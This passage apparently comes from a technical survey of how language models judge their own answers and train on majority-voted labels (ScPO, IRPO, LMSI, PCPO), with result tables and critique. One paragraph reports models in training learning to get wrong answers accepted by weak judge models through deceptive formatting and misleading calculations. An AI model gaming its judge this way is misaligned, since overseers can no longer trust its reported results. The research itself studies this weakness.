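Chen and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On five-option questions about research mathematics, Claude Sonnet answered 26.7% correctly, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. When they compared the scores it gave to a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, the correct one scored higher 48.9% of the time (counting ties as half), no better than chance. On factual questions, it answered 56.7% correctly and scored the correct answer higher 73.5% of the time.

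Committing first can also do harm when the judge's own answer is wrong. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports this on small Python tasks. One model wrote 96 programs per run, and a search kept those that scored best on visible tests and with a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests then checked whether the programs worked. On a task about merging intervals, 90 and 93 programs in two runs scored highly but failed the hidden tests, and none did when the judge committed first. On a task about parsing durations, committing first raised the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input.

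The interval task also shows the weakness of relying on one sample. Asked separately to solve it three times, Opus succeeded only once, so committing to a solution first worked partly because that solution happened to be correct. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the task all three times, and as an ordinary judge it accepted only 4 faulty programs. The study has only four tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges. Still, Zhou found the same dependence on ability in a larger coding test, which selected the program the judge rated highest out of 16 for each problem. Committing first reduced the gap between acceptance and true success from 37.8 to 22.7 points with an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

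The remedy is uncommon in practice. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found none that had the judge commit to its own answer first. Nine told the judge to work through the problem after it had been shown the answer, which is close to the instruction that failed in Zhou's experiment.

### When checking is easier than solving

A self-judge can offer more than a vote on tasks where checking an answer is easier than solving the problem again. Zhou cites earlier work from 2025 in which reinforcement learning on a model's own verdicts succeeded without reference answers on calculus integration problems and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Performance was comparable to training with a formal checker, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the qualifying standard for the MIT Integration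 Bee, a student competition.

Both tasks are hard to solve, but their answers can be checked directly. Solving a Countdown puzzle may require searching through many combinations, but checking a proposed solution takes only arithmetic. Differentiating a proposed integral to check it is usually much easier than finding the integral. The judge can make these checks without a reference answer, so it can reject the solver's most common answer when that answer fails.

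Even there, success depended on the judge. Small judge models were easy to exploit, and the models in training learned to get wrong answers accepted by using deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. GPT-4o resisted these tricks under several prompts. Prompt wording can matter a great deal for weaker judges. In Zhou's coding test, which used the same pool of programs for both prompts, Llama-3.1-8B underestimated the selected programs' success rate by 10.6 points with a strict prompt and overestimated it by 72.2 points with a lenient one.

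Comparisons across tasks support the idea that some answers are easier to check than others. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* covered nine benchmarks and found that judges helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles, GSM8K and AIME problems. They helped less with questions about science, social science and common sense, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. Song and colleagues found that Qwen-2 models gained less than one point from filtering their own answers to trivia questions.

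An easy check helps little if the model cannot carry it out. Song and colleagues also tested four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, which take only a few comparisons to verify. Filtering by the model's own verdicts raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. The researchers suggest that the smaller models' training data included plenty of worked mathematics but little checking of Sudoku grids.

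*Hard2Verify* reports a somewhat encouraging result for long mathematical arguments. Three frontier models judged the individual steps of their own solutions to difficult open-ended problems, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a judge that accepted every step would make the two shares equal. The result shows that the models could detect some of their errors, but not that they could detect most of them.

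Grade-school word problems fall between these cases. A reader can check each line of a written solution, but there is no quick way to check the final number, and a judge that sees little working has to redo the problem. Self-judging can still help on GSM8K at first. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on answers the models themselves had accepted, and the benefit of filtering shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds. The models also became less likely to produce even one correct answer in a large set of samples, possibly because their judges had rejected rare correct answers.

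## Self-consistency preference optimization, step by step

Self-consistency preference optimization (ScPO) builds preference pairs by counting final answers, without a judge. Prasad and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It follows IRPO's training loop but replaces gold labels with votes. It also drops problems on which the model's answers disagree too much, and gives more weight to pairs with a clearer vote.

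For the mathematics experiments, Prasad and colleagues used the base version of Llama-3 8B as the seed model, M0. They avoided the instruction-tuned version because its developers may have trained it on the gold answers to GSM8K and MATH.

### From eight solutions to one pair

One round with the current model $M_t$ works as follows:

1. The model samples $k = 8$ solutions to each problem, at a temperature of 0.7.
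2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution. The number of solutions that share the final answer of solution $y$ is its vote count, $V(y)$.
3. A solution with the most frequent answer becomes the chosen response $y_w$, and a solution with the least frequent answer becomes the rejected response $y_l$. If several solutions share an answer, the program picks one of them at random.
4. The pair enters the training set only if $V(y_w)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$.
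5. The model trains on these pairs and becomes $M_{t+1}$.

Each pair also gets a weight equal to its vote margin:

$$
w(x) = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}.
$$

In the earlier example, five of the eight solutions ended in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The chosen response is a solution ending in 12, the rejected response is the one ending in 9, and the pair's weight is $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$. The problem would stay in the training set at a threshold of $0.5k$, which requires four votes, but would drop out at $0.7k$, which requires 5.6.

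Prasad and colleagues set the threshold at $0.5k$ in the first round, then raised it to $0.7k$ on GSM8K and $0.6k$ on MATH, because training made the model's answers agree more often. They suggest that agreement grows because the model becomes more accurate, preference training makes its responses less varied, and ScPO in particular trains it to give its majority answer every time.

### The weighted loss

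The loss is the IRPO loss with each pair multiplied by its weight:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ScPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[w(x)\left(\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big) + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}\right)\right]
$$

The reference model in $\rho$ is $M_t$, as in IRPO. If every weight were 1, the loss would be identical to IRPO's. The pair in the example therefore has half the influence of a gold-labelled pair. A tied vote gives a weight of zero, so the pair has no effect. When eight solutions give two different answers, the largest possible margin is seven votes to one, which gives a weight of 0.75.

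The weight builds on Wang and colleagues' suggestion to treat low agreement as a sign that the model cannot answer the question reliably. The weight also multiplies the NLL term, so training pushes the model less strongly toward a chosen solution when that solution is doubtful.

Prasad and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, five times the $\beta$ IRPO used on GSM8K. For a 200-token solution, the DPO term at the start of training pushes up the chosen response 50 times as strongly as the NLL term, compared with ten times in IRPO. The NLL term becomes stronger only when the expression inside $\sigma$ exceeds about 4.6.

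To test the weighting, they trained on the same pairs with every weight set to 1. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Loss and measure | GSM8K, M1 | GSM8K, M2 | MATH, M1 | MATH, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, greedy | 61.03 | 63.91 | 17.36 | 19.72 |
| Unweighted, greedy | 58.53 | 62.62 | 15.92 | 18.74 |
| Weighted, voted (maj@8) | 71.49 | 71.11 | 25.70 | 24.58 |
| Unweighted, voted (maj@8) | 69.07 | 69.90 | 25.34 | 25.58 |

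Weighting raised greedy accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but their consistency is encouraging. The unweighted model had higher voted accuracy on MATH after two rounds, so Prasad and colleagues are not quite right to say that the weighted loss did better in every case. Most of ScPO's benefit does not depend on the weights. Even without them, one round raised greedy accuracy on GSM8K from 41.17% to 58.53%.

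### Errors in voted pairs

In the example, the pair always prefers 12 to 9. Its effect depends on the correct answer:

| Correct answer | Pair | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | correct over wrong | favors the correct answer |
| 15 | wrong over wrong | favors one mistake over another |
| 9 | wrong over correct | trains against the correct answer |
| Any other number | wrong over wrong | favors one mistake over another |

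The reversed pair is the most harmful, but it can occur only if the model samples the correct answer and that answer is among the least frequent. Reversed pairs are therefore uncommon on very hard problems. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, eight samples include a correct solution only about 15% of the time, so a wrong majority usually produces a pair of two wrong answers.

The weight doesn't help when a large majority of solutions agree on a wrong answer. If seven of eight solutions share a mistake and the eighth is correct, the pair that prefers the wrong answer gets a weight of 0.75, more than the correct pair in the example.

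As with gold labels, the preferred solution can contain bad reasoning even when the pair is in the right order. ScPO picks that solution at random from those with the majority answer. The program that compares answers can also cause errors. If it treated 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, ScPO could pair two correct solutions and train the model to prefer one way of writing the number.

### Choosing the threshold

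A higher threshold removes more pairs whose majority answer is wrong, but it also leaves fewer pairs to train on. Prasad and colleagues measured this trade-off on MATH by training M1 with four thresholds. They used the gold answers to calculate the accuracy margin, which is the accuracy of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones.

| Threshold | Votes needed out of 8 | Pairs | Accuracy margin | Greedy accuracy of M1 |
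|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1k$ | 1 | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.44% |
| $0.3k$ | 3 | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.34% |
| $0.5k$ | 4 | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.36% |
| $0.7k$ | 6 | under 700 | 68 points | 14.76% |

The untrained model scored 14.46%. The lowest threshold filters out nothing, because every answer has at least one vote, but training with it still raised the score by one point. The best threshold raised the score by 2.9 points, and the strictest by only 0.3. The strictest threshold left fewer than 700 pairs, which Prasad and colleagues suspect were too few and too similar to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

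The accuracy margin is also the share of pairs in the right order, with a correct chosen response and a wrong rejected one, minus the share in the reverse order. Pairs with two wrong answers count toward neither share. At $0.5k$, between 57% and 79% of the pairs must be in the right order. If reversed pairs are rare, the true share is close to 57%, and most of the other pairs compare two wrong answers.

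Multiplying the margin by the number of pairs gives the surplus of correctly ordered pairs over reversed ones. This surplus is about 1,200 at the lowest threshold, 1,060 at $0.3k$, 1,030 at $0.5k$ and 480 at $0.7k$. Raising the threshold from its lowest value to $0.5k$ removed nearly three quarters of the pairs but only a seventh of the surplus. Raising it again to $0.7k$ cut the surplus by more than half, which fits the sharp drop in accuracy.

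These figures are approximate. About 1,200 of the 1,800 pairs in the main MATH run came from newly written problems, which have no gold answers, so the margin was presumably measured only on the original problems.

### How well votes track correctness

The threshold and the weights make sense only if answers with more votes are more likely to be correct. Prasad and colleagues measured this with Somers' D. When a correct response is compared with a wrong one, Somers' D is the share of comparisons in which the correct response has more votes, minus the share in which it has fewer. A value of 1 means that the correct response always has more votes, and 0 means that votes don't predict correctness. If there are no ties, a value of 0.80 means that the correct response has more votes 90% of the time.

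With eight samples, Somers' D was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The calculation covered only the most and least frequent answers to each problem. ScPO trains on these responses, but they should also be the easiest to tell apart.

More samples made the vote more informative. On GSM8K, Somers' D was 0.39 with two samples, 0.65 with four, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen. With two samples, two different answers always tie, so the vote cannot rank them. On ZebraLogic, Somers' D rose from 0.66 with two samples to 0.92 with eight, and using sixteen added only 0.01. Prasad and colleagues chose eight samples for mathematics to save computing time.

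A high value does not mean most voted labels are correct. On ZebraLogic, the seed model solved only 11.6% of the puzzles in a single attempt. Votes could still separate the few correct solutions from the wrong ones, probably because a puzzle has so many possible wrong solutions that the model rarely repeats one by chance.

Other research supports the link between agreement and accuracy on short-answer problems. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues found that answers to GSM8K training questions were more often correct when they had larger vote shares, and that wrong majority answers tended to have small shares. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) treats this link as a main advantage of voting and reports good calibration on MATH.

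On other tasks, a larger majority may not mean an answer is more likely to be correct. *SCOPE* (2026) tested voting on a task where a language model judges which of two responses is better. Taking the majority of five verdicts improved accuracy, but in five of six test cases the size of the majority was no better than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. This is likely because there are only two possible verdicts, so all wrong votes agree with one another.

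### New problems and extra samples

ScPO can also use problems that no one has answered. Prasad and colleagues generated these by showing a model four problems from the training set and asking for one new problem of similar difficulty. Some earlier methods also required the model to write a correct answer to each new problem, but ScPO does not need one because it takes its labels from the vote.

Prasad and colleagues generated these problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct rather than the model being trained. Instruction training probably helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct write clear, solvable questions, so the results don't show that a base model could produce its own training problems.

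The vote threshold then filters the new problems. If a problem lacks necessary information, the model's answers will probably vary too much for it to pass. But the filter also removes sound but hard problems. Only about 600 of the 6,700 original MATH problems passed in the first round. The filter can also keep a badly worded problem if the model misreads it the same way each time.

The first round on GSM8K used 5,300 original problems and no new ones. The second used 1,400 original problems and 5,100 new ones, so most of its pairs came from problems without gold answers. On MATH, the number of original problems that passed the filter doubled to 1,200 in the second round, even though the threshold was higher. One benefit of iterating is that a more consistent model can label problems it could not label before.

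Greater consistency also makes rejected responses harder to find, just as rising accuracy did in IRPO. Prasad and colleagues therefore sampled eight more solutions at a temperature of 1.2 to get more varied answers. This keeps more problems in use, but the rejected response may then differ from the chosen one in ways unrelated to mathematics. Sampling at a high temperature can produce clumsy or garbled text, and the model may learn to avoid that instead of its usual mistakes.

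### Adding gold labels where they exist

A semi-supervised version of ScPO uses both labelled and unlabelled problems. It builds pairs from the labelled problems as in IRPO and gives each of these pairs a weight of 1. For the unlabelled problems, it builds pairs by the usual vote.

This version gives the best indication of what the new problems contribute. On GSM8K, one round of training on 4,400 gold-labelled pairs gave 61.41% accuracy with greedy decoding. Adding 1,900 voted pairs from newly written problems raised it to 63.61%. That is 29 more correct answers on the test set, a gain that could be due to chance, but the voted pairs clearly did no serious harm.

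### Earlier training on voted answers

In 2022, two years before ScPO, Huang, Gu and colleagues trained a model on its own voted answers and called the result Language Model Self-Improved (LMSI). PaLM-540B wrote 32 solutions to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate every solution that reached the most frequent answer. They also had the model write new questions and kept only those with a highly confident answer, as ScPO later did.

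Each solution was turned into four training examples to keep the model from depending on one prompt style. Two included the reasoning and two gave only the answer, and one of each kind had worked examples in the prompt. A question could have up to 32 solutions, and so supply up to 128 training examples.

LMSI raised PaLM's majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4% to 82.1%. On most of the six datasets tested, a single answer from the trained model was about as accurate as the original model's majority vote, or better.

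LMSI has no explicit weights, but confident answers still have more influence on training because it keeps every solution that reaches the majority answer. A question on which 30 of 32 solutions agree therefore supplies three times as many training solutions as one on which ten agree. ScPO uses only one chosen response per problem, so it needs the weight to get a similar effect.

Prasad and colleagues compared ScPO with their own version of LMSI and with pairs chosen by an external reward model, ArmoRM. Each of these pairs consisted of the sampled responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. The table gives greedy accuracy in percent after two rounds.

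| Training | Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | Llama-3 8B, MATH | Llama-3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model M0) | 41.17 | 14.46 | 43.14 | 15.70 |
| LMSI | 56.71 | 16.96 | 52.39 | 15.94 |
| Pairs from the reward model | 50.11 | 18.08 | 60.04 | 20.74 |
| ScPO | 63.91 | 19.72 | 64.22 | 23.20 |

ScPO did best in all four columns, and with Llama-3 it came within a point of IRPO trained on gold labels. The cleanest comparison with LMSI is the first round on GSM8K with Llama-3, because both methods used the same number of original problems (5,300) and no new ones. LMSI reached 53.53%, ScPO without weights 58.53%, and full ScPO 61.03%, so about two thirds of ScPO's advantage came from training on pairs and the rest from the weights. Rejected responses seem to help even when they are selected by votes, as they did when selected with gold labels in IRPO.

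The comparison with the reward model is less even. ArmoRM's training data included data from GSM8K and MATH, which should have made it stronger on these tests. It also provided more pairs from the original problems, because a reward model can score any set of responses. However, the reward-model runs used no newly written problems. On MATH with Llama-3.1, the reward-model run led ScPO after one round, 20.68% to 19.38%, and fell behind only in the second.

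Prasad and colleagues checked the labels from voting and from the ArmoRM reward model against the gold answers. ArmoRM put more pairs in the wrong order than voting did on all three datasets. Voting produced more ties, but ties have no weight in the ScPO loss, so they only use computing time. On ZebraLogic, which was unlike ArmoRM's training data, the share of pairs in the right order was 12.3 percentage points higher with voting.

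### Logic puzzles

ZebraLogic tests whether the method works outside mathematics. It is a set of 1,000 puzzles about a row of two to six houses (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, *ZebraLogic*, 2025). Each house has a resident with two to six attributes, such as a name and a favorite drink. The solver must use clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house" to work out which attribute belongs to which house. Each puzzle has exactly one solution. A grid of $N$ houses and $M$ attributes has $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements, which is 1,296 for three houses with four attributes and about $10^{17}$ for the largest puzzles.

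The whole completed grid counts as the final answer in the vote, so two solutions agree only if every cell matches. Because matches are less frequent than on word problems, Prasad and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per puzzle and required only two matching grids in the first round, then eight in the second. The seed model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

ZebraLogic has no training set, so "Self-Consistency Preference Optimization" trained the model on the test puzzles, without the solutions. The model also wrote variants of these puzzles, changing the names and attributes while keeping the logic as similar as possible. The first round used about 400 original puzzles and 2,000 variants.

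| Model | All puzzles | Easy puzzles | Hard puzzles | Correct cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, M0 | 11.6% | 40.0% | 0.4% | 39.1% |
| Reward-model pairs, M1 | 11.3% | 37.9% | 1.0% | 42.1% |
| LMSI, M2 | 16.8% | 53.6% | 2.5% | 46.9% |
| ScPO, M1 | 17.0% | 54.3% | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| ScPO, M2 | 18.1% | 58.2% | 2.5% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, untrained | 17.2% | 52.1% | 3.6% | 42.9% |

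After two rounds, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 65 more puzzles than before. The scores imply that about 280 of the 1,000 puzzles count as easy, so roughly 50 of the 65 were easy. The second round improved results only on the easy puzzles, and the share of correct cells fell. LMSI, which uses no rejected responses, achieved most of the same gain, solving 13 fewer puzzles than ScPO.

Prasad and colleagues emphasise that the trained model beat Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but the difference is nine puzzles, and the larger model had not trained on the test puzzles or their variants. The result shows that voting can help a model with a particular set of unsolved problems, but not how well the model would do on new puzzles. Reasoning models were already far ahead, and Lin and colleagues report 81.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 78.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

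A separate experiment on GSM8K and MATH gives some idea of how much training on test problems can add. For a third round, Prasad and colleagues built pairs from the unlabelled test problems instead of the training problems. Greedy accuracy reached 65.35% on GSM8K and 20.00% on MATH, compared with 64.21% and 19.76% after an ordinary third round. These effects are small, but the model had already trained on thousands of similar problems, whereas on ZebraLogic it had only the test puzzles and their variants to train on.

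The same approach can extend to other outputs if a program can tell when two of them are equivalent. *RobustFlow* (2025) applies the ScPO loss to workflows, plans that divide a task among several steps or agents. It converts each workflow to a graph and counts identical graphs as votes. It also pools the votes across different phrasings of the same request and uses the same chosen workflow for all of them, so that the model learns to ignore the wording.

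### Gold labels in the tuning

Prasad and colleagues built the preference pairs for unsupervised ScPO without gold labels, but they used some gold labels for tuning. They set aside about 800 labelled problems from each of the GSM8K and MATH training sets as a development set and chose the vote threshold by accuracy on these problems. They also trained for ten passes over the pairs, measured accuracy after each pass and kept the best version.

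On MATH, a threshold of $0.7k$ instead of $0.5k$ would have lost nearly all of the first-round gain. Choosing the threshold by the accuracy margin of the pairs would not have prevented this, because the margin was highest at $0.7k$. Calculating the margin also requires gold labels.

Choosing the best pass may also have protected the model from training too long. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, about seven times the rate in IRPO and five times the rate at which Xiong and colleagues saw DPO damage their model's reasoning. The NLL term may have made the higher rate safer, and the development set would have let Prasad and colleagues discard any pass that lowered accuracy.

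ZebraLogic had no development set, so "Self-Consistency Preference Optimization" used the number of training passes that had worked best on MATH. Gold labels from MATH therefore helped tune training on ZebraLogic, and the model still improved. Someone with no labels for a new task could borrow settings in the same way, though the best threshold may differ if the model's answers agree with each other much more or much less often than they did on MATH.

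## Voted pairs compared with gold-labelled pairs

Prasad and colleagues trained the same base models on voted pairs with ScPO and on gold-labelled pairs with their own version of IRPO, so the two kinds of label can be compared directly. ScPO roughly matched gold-label training in greedy accuracy, but gold labels gave higher voted accuracy throughout. Their abstract's description of ScPO as closing the gap with gold-label training is therefore roughly true only of greedy accuracy.

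### ScPO and IRPO after two rounds

The table gives test accuracy in percent, with eight samples per problem for the voted scores.

| Model and test set | Seed, greedy | ScPO, greedy | IRPO, greedy | Seed, voted | ScPO, voted | IRPO, voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | 41.17 | 63.91 | 64.29 | 51.80 | 71.11 | 72.56 |
| Llama-3 8B, MATH | 14.46 | 19.72 | 20.32 | 18.20 | 24.58 | 26.88 |
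| Llama-3.1 8B, GSM8K | 43.14 | 64.22 | 65.50 | 59.59 | 75.13 | 79.61 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MATH | 15.70 | 23.20 | 22.86 | 24.62 | 30.10 | 32.30 |

Prasad and colleagues report no error bars, but the sampling error can be estimated. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ problems, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 1.3 points on GSM8K (1,319 problems) and 0.6 points on MATH (5,000 problems). For the difference between two models, it is about 1.9 and 0.8 points if their results are independent, and probably a little smaller in practice because both models answer the same problems. These estimates leave out variation between training runs.

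By this standard, the greedy scores are a tie. IRPO led by 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3 points in three comparisons and trailed by 0.3 in the fourth. In voted accuracy, IRPO's 1.5-point lead with Llama-3 on GSM8K could be due to chance, but its leads of 2.2 to 4.5 points in the other three comparisons all exceed two standard errors. Prasad and colleagues put the voted gap for Llama-3 at less than 2 points, although it was 2.3 on MATH. IRPO had also led in voted accuracy after the first round, by 1.2 to 4.1 points.

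Part of the difference is probably because ScPO makes a model's answers agree more often, so voting adds less. With Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, voting raised accuracy by 10.9 points over greedy decoding after ScPO and by 14.1 points after IRPO. The increase was also smaller after ScPO in the other three comparisons. Gold labels can also correct a wrong majority answer, which voting cannot do.

The two methods are about equally good for a user who asks for one answer, but a user who can generate eight samples per problem would do better with the gold-trained model. The voted score also matters for further label-free training, because the vote supplies the next round's labels.

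With greedy decoding, ScPO and IRPO tied on MATH only in the second round. After one round, IRPO led by 1.3 points with Llama-3 and by 3.0 points with Llama-3.1. In the second round with Llama-3.1, ScPO gained 3.8 points and IRPO only 0.5. ScPO's training set had grown from about 1,800 pairs to 3,100, and more than half of the new set came from model-written problems.

Prasad and colleagues are inconsistent about how many rounds ScPO took to reach its GSM8K score. In one passage they attribute a gain of 22.74 points to a single round, but the rise from 41.17% to 63.91% took two rounds, the first of which added 19.86 points.

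### Different problems, weights and numbers of pairs

ScPO and IRPO differed in the number and source of their training pairs as well as in their labels. In the second round on GSM8K with Llama-3, ScPO trained on 6,500 pairs, most of them from newly written problems, while IRPO trained on 5,700 pairs from original problems. With Llama-3.1, ScPO had 10,400 pairs and IRPO had 5,800. IRPO could not use the new problems because they had no gold answers. Being able to use them is an advantage of voting, but it means that the final scores do not isolate the effect of label quality.

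The first round on GSM8K with Llama-3, where neither method used new problems, is the closest to a clean comparison. ScPO reached 61.03% and IRPO 61.41%, a difference of five questions. ScPO still had more pairs (5,300 versus 4,400), since voting can produce a pair even when no solution is correct.

ScPO also weights pairs by their vote margins, so its unweighted version better shows how good the voted labels are on their own. On Llama-3, gold labels beat this version in greedy accuracy by 2.9 points after one round and 1.7 after two on GSM8K, and by 2.7 and 1.6 points on MATH. The GSM8K differences could be due to chance, but the first-round difference on MATH is more than three standard errors. Voted labels therefore seem somewhat worse than gold labels when the loss treats all pairs alike. Weighting recovered between about half and nine tenths of the difference. This is a fair advantage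 for ScPO, since the vote already produces the margins.

The gold baseline might also have been stronger with more pairs per problem. The IRPO training sets in this comparison never contained more pairs than the 6,700 available problems, which suggests at most one pair per problem, while the original IRPO experiment used up to ten. However, doubling the number of pairs per problem helped only slightly in that experiment.

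The seed models also had no instruction training, so some of the 20-point gain in the first round on GSM8K may come from learning to finish a solution and state the answer in the required format. Training with either type of label would teach this, since a chosen solution must end in an answer that the program can read. This shared gain would make the two methods look more similar than their labels are. Prasad and colleagues do not measure how much of the improvement came from formatting.

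### Adding voted pairs to gold-labelled pairs

The table compares IRPO after two rounds with the semi-supervised version of ScPO, which adds voted pairs from new problems to the gold-labelled ones.

| Model and test set | IRPO, greedy | Gold plus votes, greedy | IRPO, voted | Gold plus votes, voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | 64.29 | 66.64 | 72.56 | 74.75 |
| Llama-3 8B, MATH | 20.32 | 20.48 | 26.88 | 26.92 |
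| Llama-3.1 8B, GSM8K | 65.50 | 68.46 | 79.61 | 79.75 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MATH | 22.86 | 24.36 | 32.30 | 32.64 |

The combination scored higher in all eight comparisons, but by less than half a point in four of them. Prasad and colleagues highlight a gain of 1.24 points on MATH with Llama-3 after one round, but this fell to 0.16 points after the second.

The combined method also trained on more pairs than IRPO, with 10,200 compared with 5,700 in the second round on GSM8K with Llama-3. The results show that voted pairs from extra problems can help after the gold labels run out, but not that each voted pair is as useful as a gold-labelled one. Testing that would require gold answers for the new problems, so that both methods could train on the same problems.

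The extra pairs may partly substitute for extra training. With Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, adding 5,400 voted pairs in the first round raised greedy accuracy from 60.05% to 65.60%. IRPO reached 65.50% by training for a second round on gold labels alone.

### The same problems for both methods

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, removed the difference in training problems by giving ScPO and IRPO, two baselines for their own method, the same pool of 30,000 problems. A quarter came from GSM8K, a quarter from MATH and the rest from two other collections. Each round used 15,000 problems, with 16 sampled solutions per problem.

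The table shows accuracy in percent before training and after two rounds. Each cell gives greedy accuracy followed by voted accuracy with eight samples. MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Model | GSM8K, seed | GSM8K, IRPO | GSM8K, ScPO | MATH-500, seed | MATH-500, IRPO | MATH-500, ScPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 / 81.6 | 81.1 / 88.4 | 81.6 / 88.6 | 30.8 / 34.2 | 30.6 / 36.6 | 32.2 / 36.4 |
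| Mathstral-7B | 84.3 / 91.4 | 87.7 / 91.4 | 87.6 / 92.3 | 57.2 / 63.2 | 58.4 / 66.8 | 60.4 / 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.3 / 94.0 | 92.3 / 93.9 | 92.3 / 93.9 | 76.4 / 81.2 | 77.6 / 81.2 | 76.8 / 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 92.9 / 93.9 | 92.7 / 93.9 | 93.1 / 94.0 | 81.0 / 83.0 | 79.8 / 83.6 | 80.8 / 83.0 |

Gold labels showed no advantage here, even in voted accuracy. Yang and colleagues also tested on OlympiadBench and AMC 2023, which makes 16 combinations of model and test set. ScPO had the higher greedy score in ten of them and IRPO in four, with two ties. ScPO also had the higher voted score in ten and IRPO in three, with three ties.

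Most of these differences are too small to rank the methods. On MATH-500, the standard error of a single score is about two points. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so ScPO's leads of 2.5 to 7.5 points under greedy decoding are differences of one to three problems per model.

The Qwen results are weak evidence about either kind of label, because neither method changed those models' GSM8K accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The most informative result is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, where both methods raised greedy accuracy by about ten points and their final scores differed by half a point.

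Several features of the experiment may have made the two methods' results more similar. The learning rate was a fiftieth of the one in the original ScPO experiments, which limited how much either set of labels could change the model. The models had also already been instruction-tuned, possibly on data that included the gold answers. If the models' majority answers to the training problems were mostly right, votes and gold labels would have produced nearly the same pairs.

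It is also unclear whether Yang and colleagues' version of the ScPO baseline used gold labels. They say that it selects the most frequent answer, but also that it considers both correctness and frequency.

In a separate test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on each set of pairs with the plain DPO loss, without weights or an NLL term. On GSM8K, greedy accuracy was 81.7% with gold pairs and 81.3% with voted pairs. On MATH-500, voted pairs gave higher accuracy than gold pairs with both greedy decoding (31.6% against 30.0%) and voting (38.8% against 35.8%). The similar results from the two kinds of labels in this setting therefore did not depend on ScPO's weighting.

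### Choosing which solutions to pair

Yang and colleagues' probability-consistent preference optimization (PCPO) also starts from gold labels. It addresses which of several correct solutions to pair with a given wrong one, a choice that IRPO and ScPO leave to chance or to sampling order.

For each wrong solution, PCPO first finds the eight correct solutions that need the fewest edits to turn into it. It then matches the tokens that the two solutions share and compares the probabilities that the model gave them:

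$$
s(y_w, y_l) = \frac{1}{|y_l|} \sum_{t} \exp\big(-\,|\log p_w(t) - \log p_l(t)|\big).
$$

The sum runs over the shared tokens, and $p_w(t)$ and $p_l(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ in the correct and the wrong solution. A token adds 1 to the sum if the two probabilities are equal and 0.5 if one is twice the other. PCPO pairs the wrong solution with the correct one that has the highest score, and it multiplies the loss on that pair by the score.

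One example is a problem about the cost of DVDs with a 15% discount on some of them. Two wrong solutions give 15% of $264 as $45 instead of $39.60. Each closely follows the wording of one of two correct solutions. Pairs with matching wording score about 0.79, while the others score between 0.53 and 0.56. The solutions in a matching pair differ mainly in the arithmetic, so DPO has less irrelevant variation to learn from.

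With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PCPO reached 82.8% on GSM8K, 1.7 points above IRPO and 1.2 above ScPO. With Mathstral, it reached 89.0%, 1.3 points above IRPO. On this test, how a method used its gold labels mattered more than whether the labels were gold or voted. But much of PCPO's gain came from its loss function. With plain DPO, PCPO's pairs brought Llama to 81.9%, only 0.2 points above ordinary gold pairs.

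PCPO needed about 15% more computing time per round. Yang and colleagues list its dependence on gold answers as a limitation. But the score uses only the text and the model's probabilities, so it could also help to match voted solutions, though they did not test this.

### Voting after a debate

Another way to improve a voted label is to let the samples influence one another before the vote. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, had three copies of a model solve a problem, read one another's solutions and answer again. They used the majority answer in the second round as the label, then trained the model with DPO to prefer solutions that reached this answer over solutions that did not.

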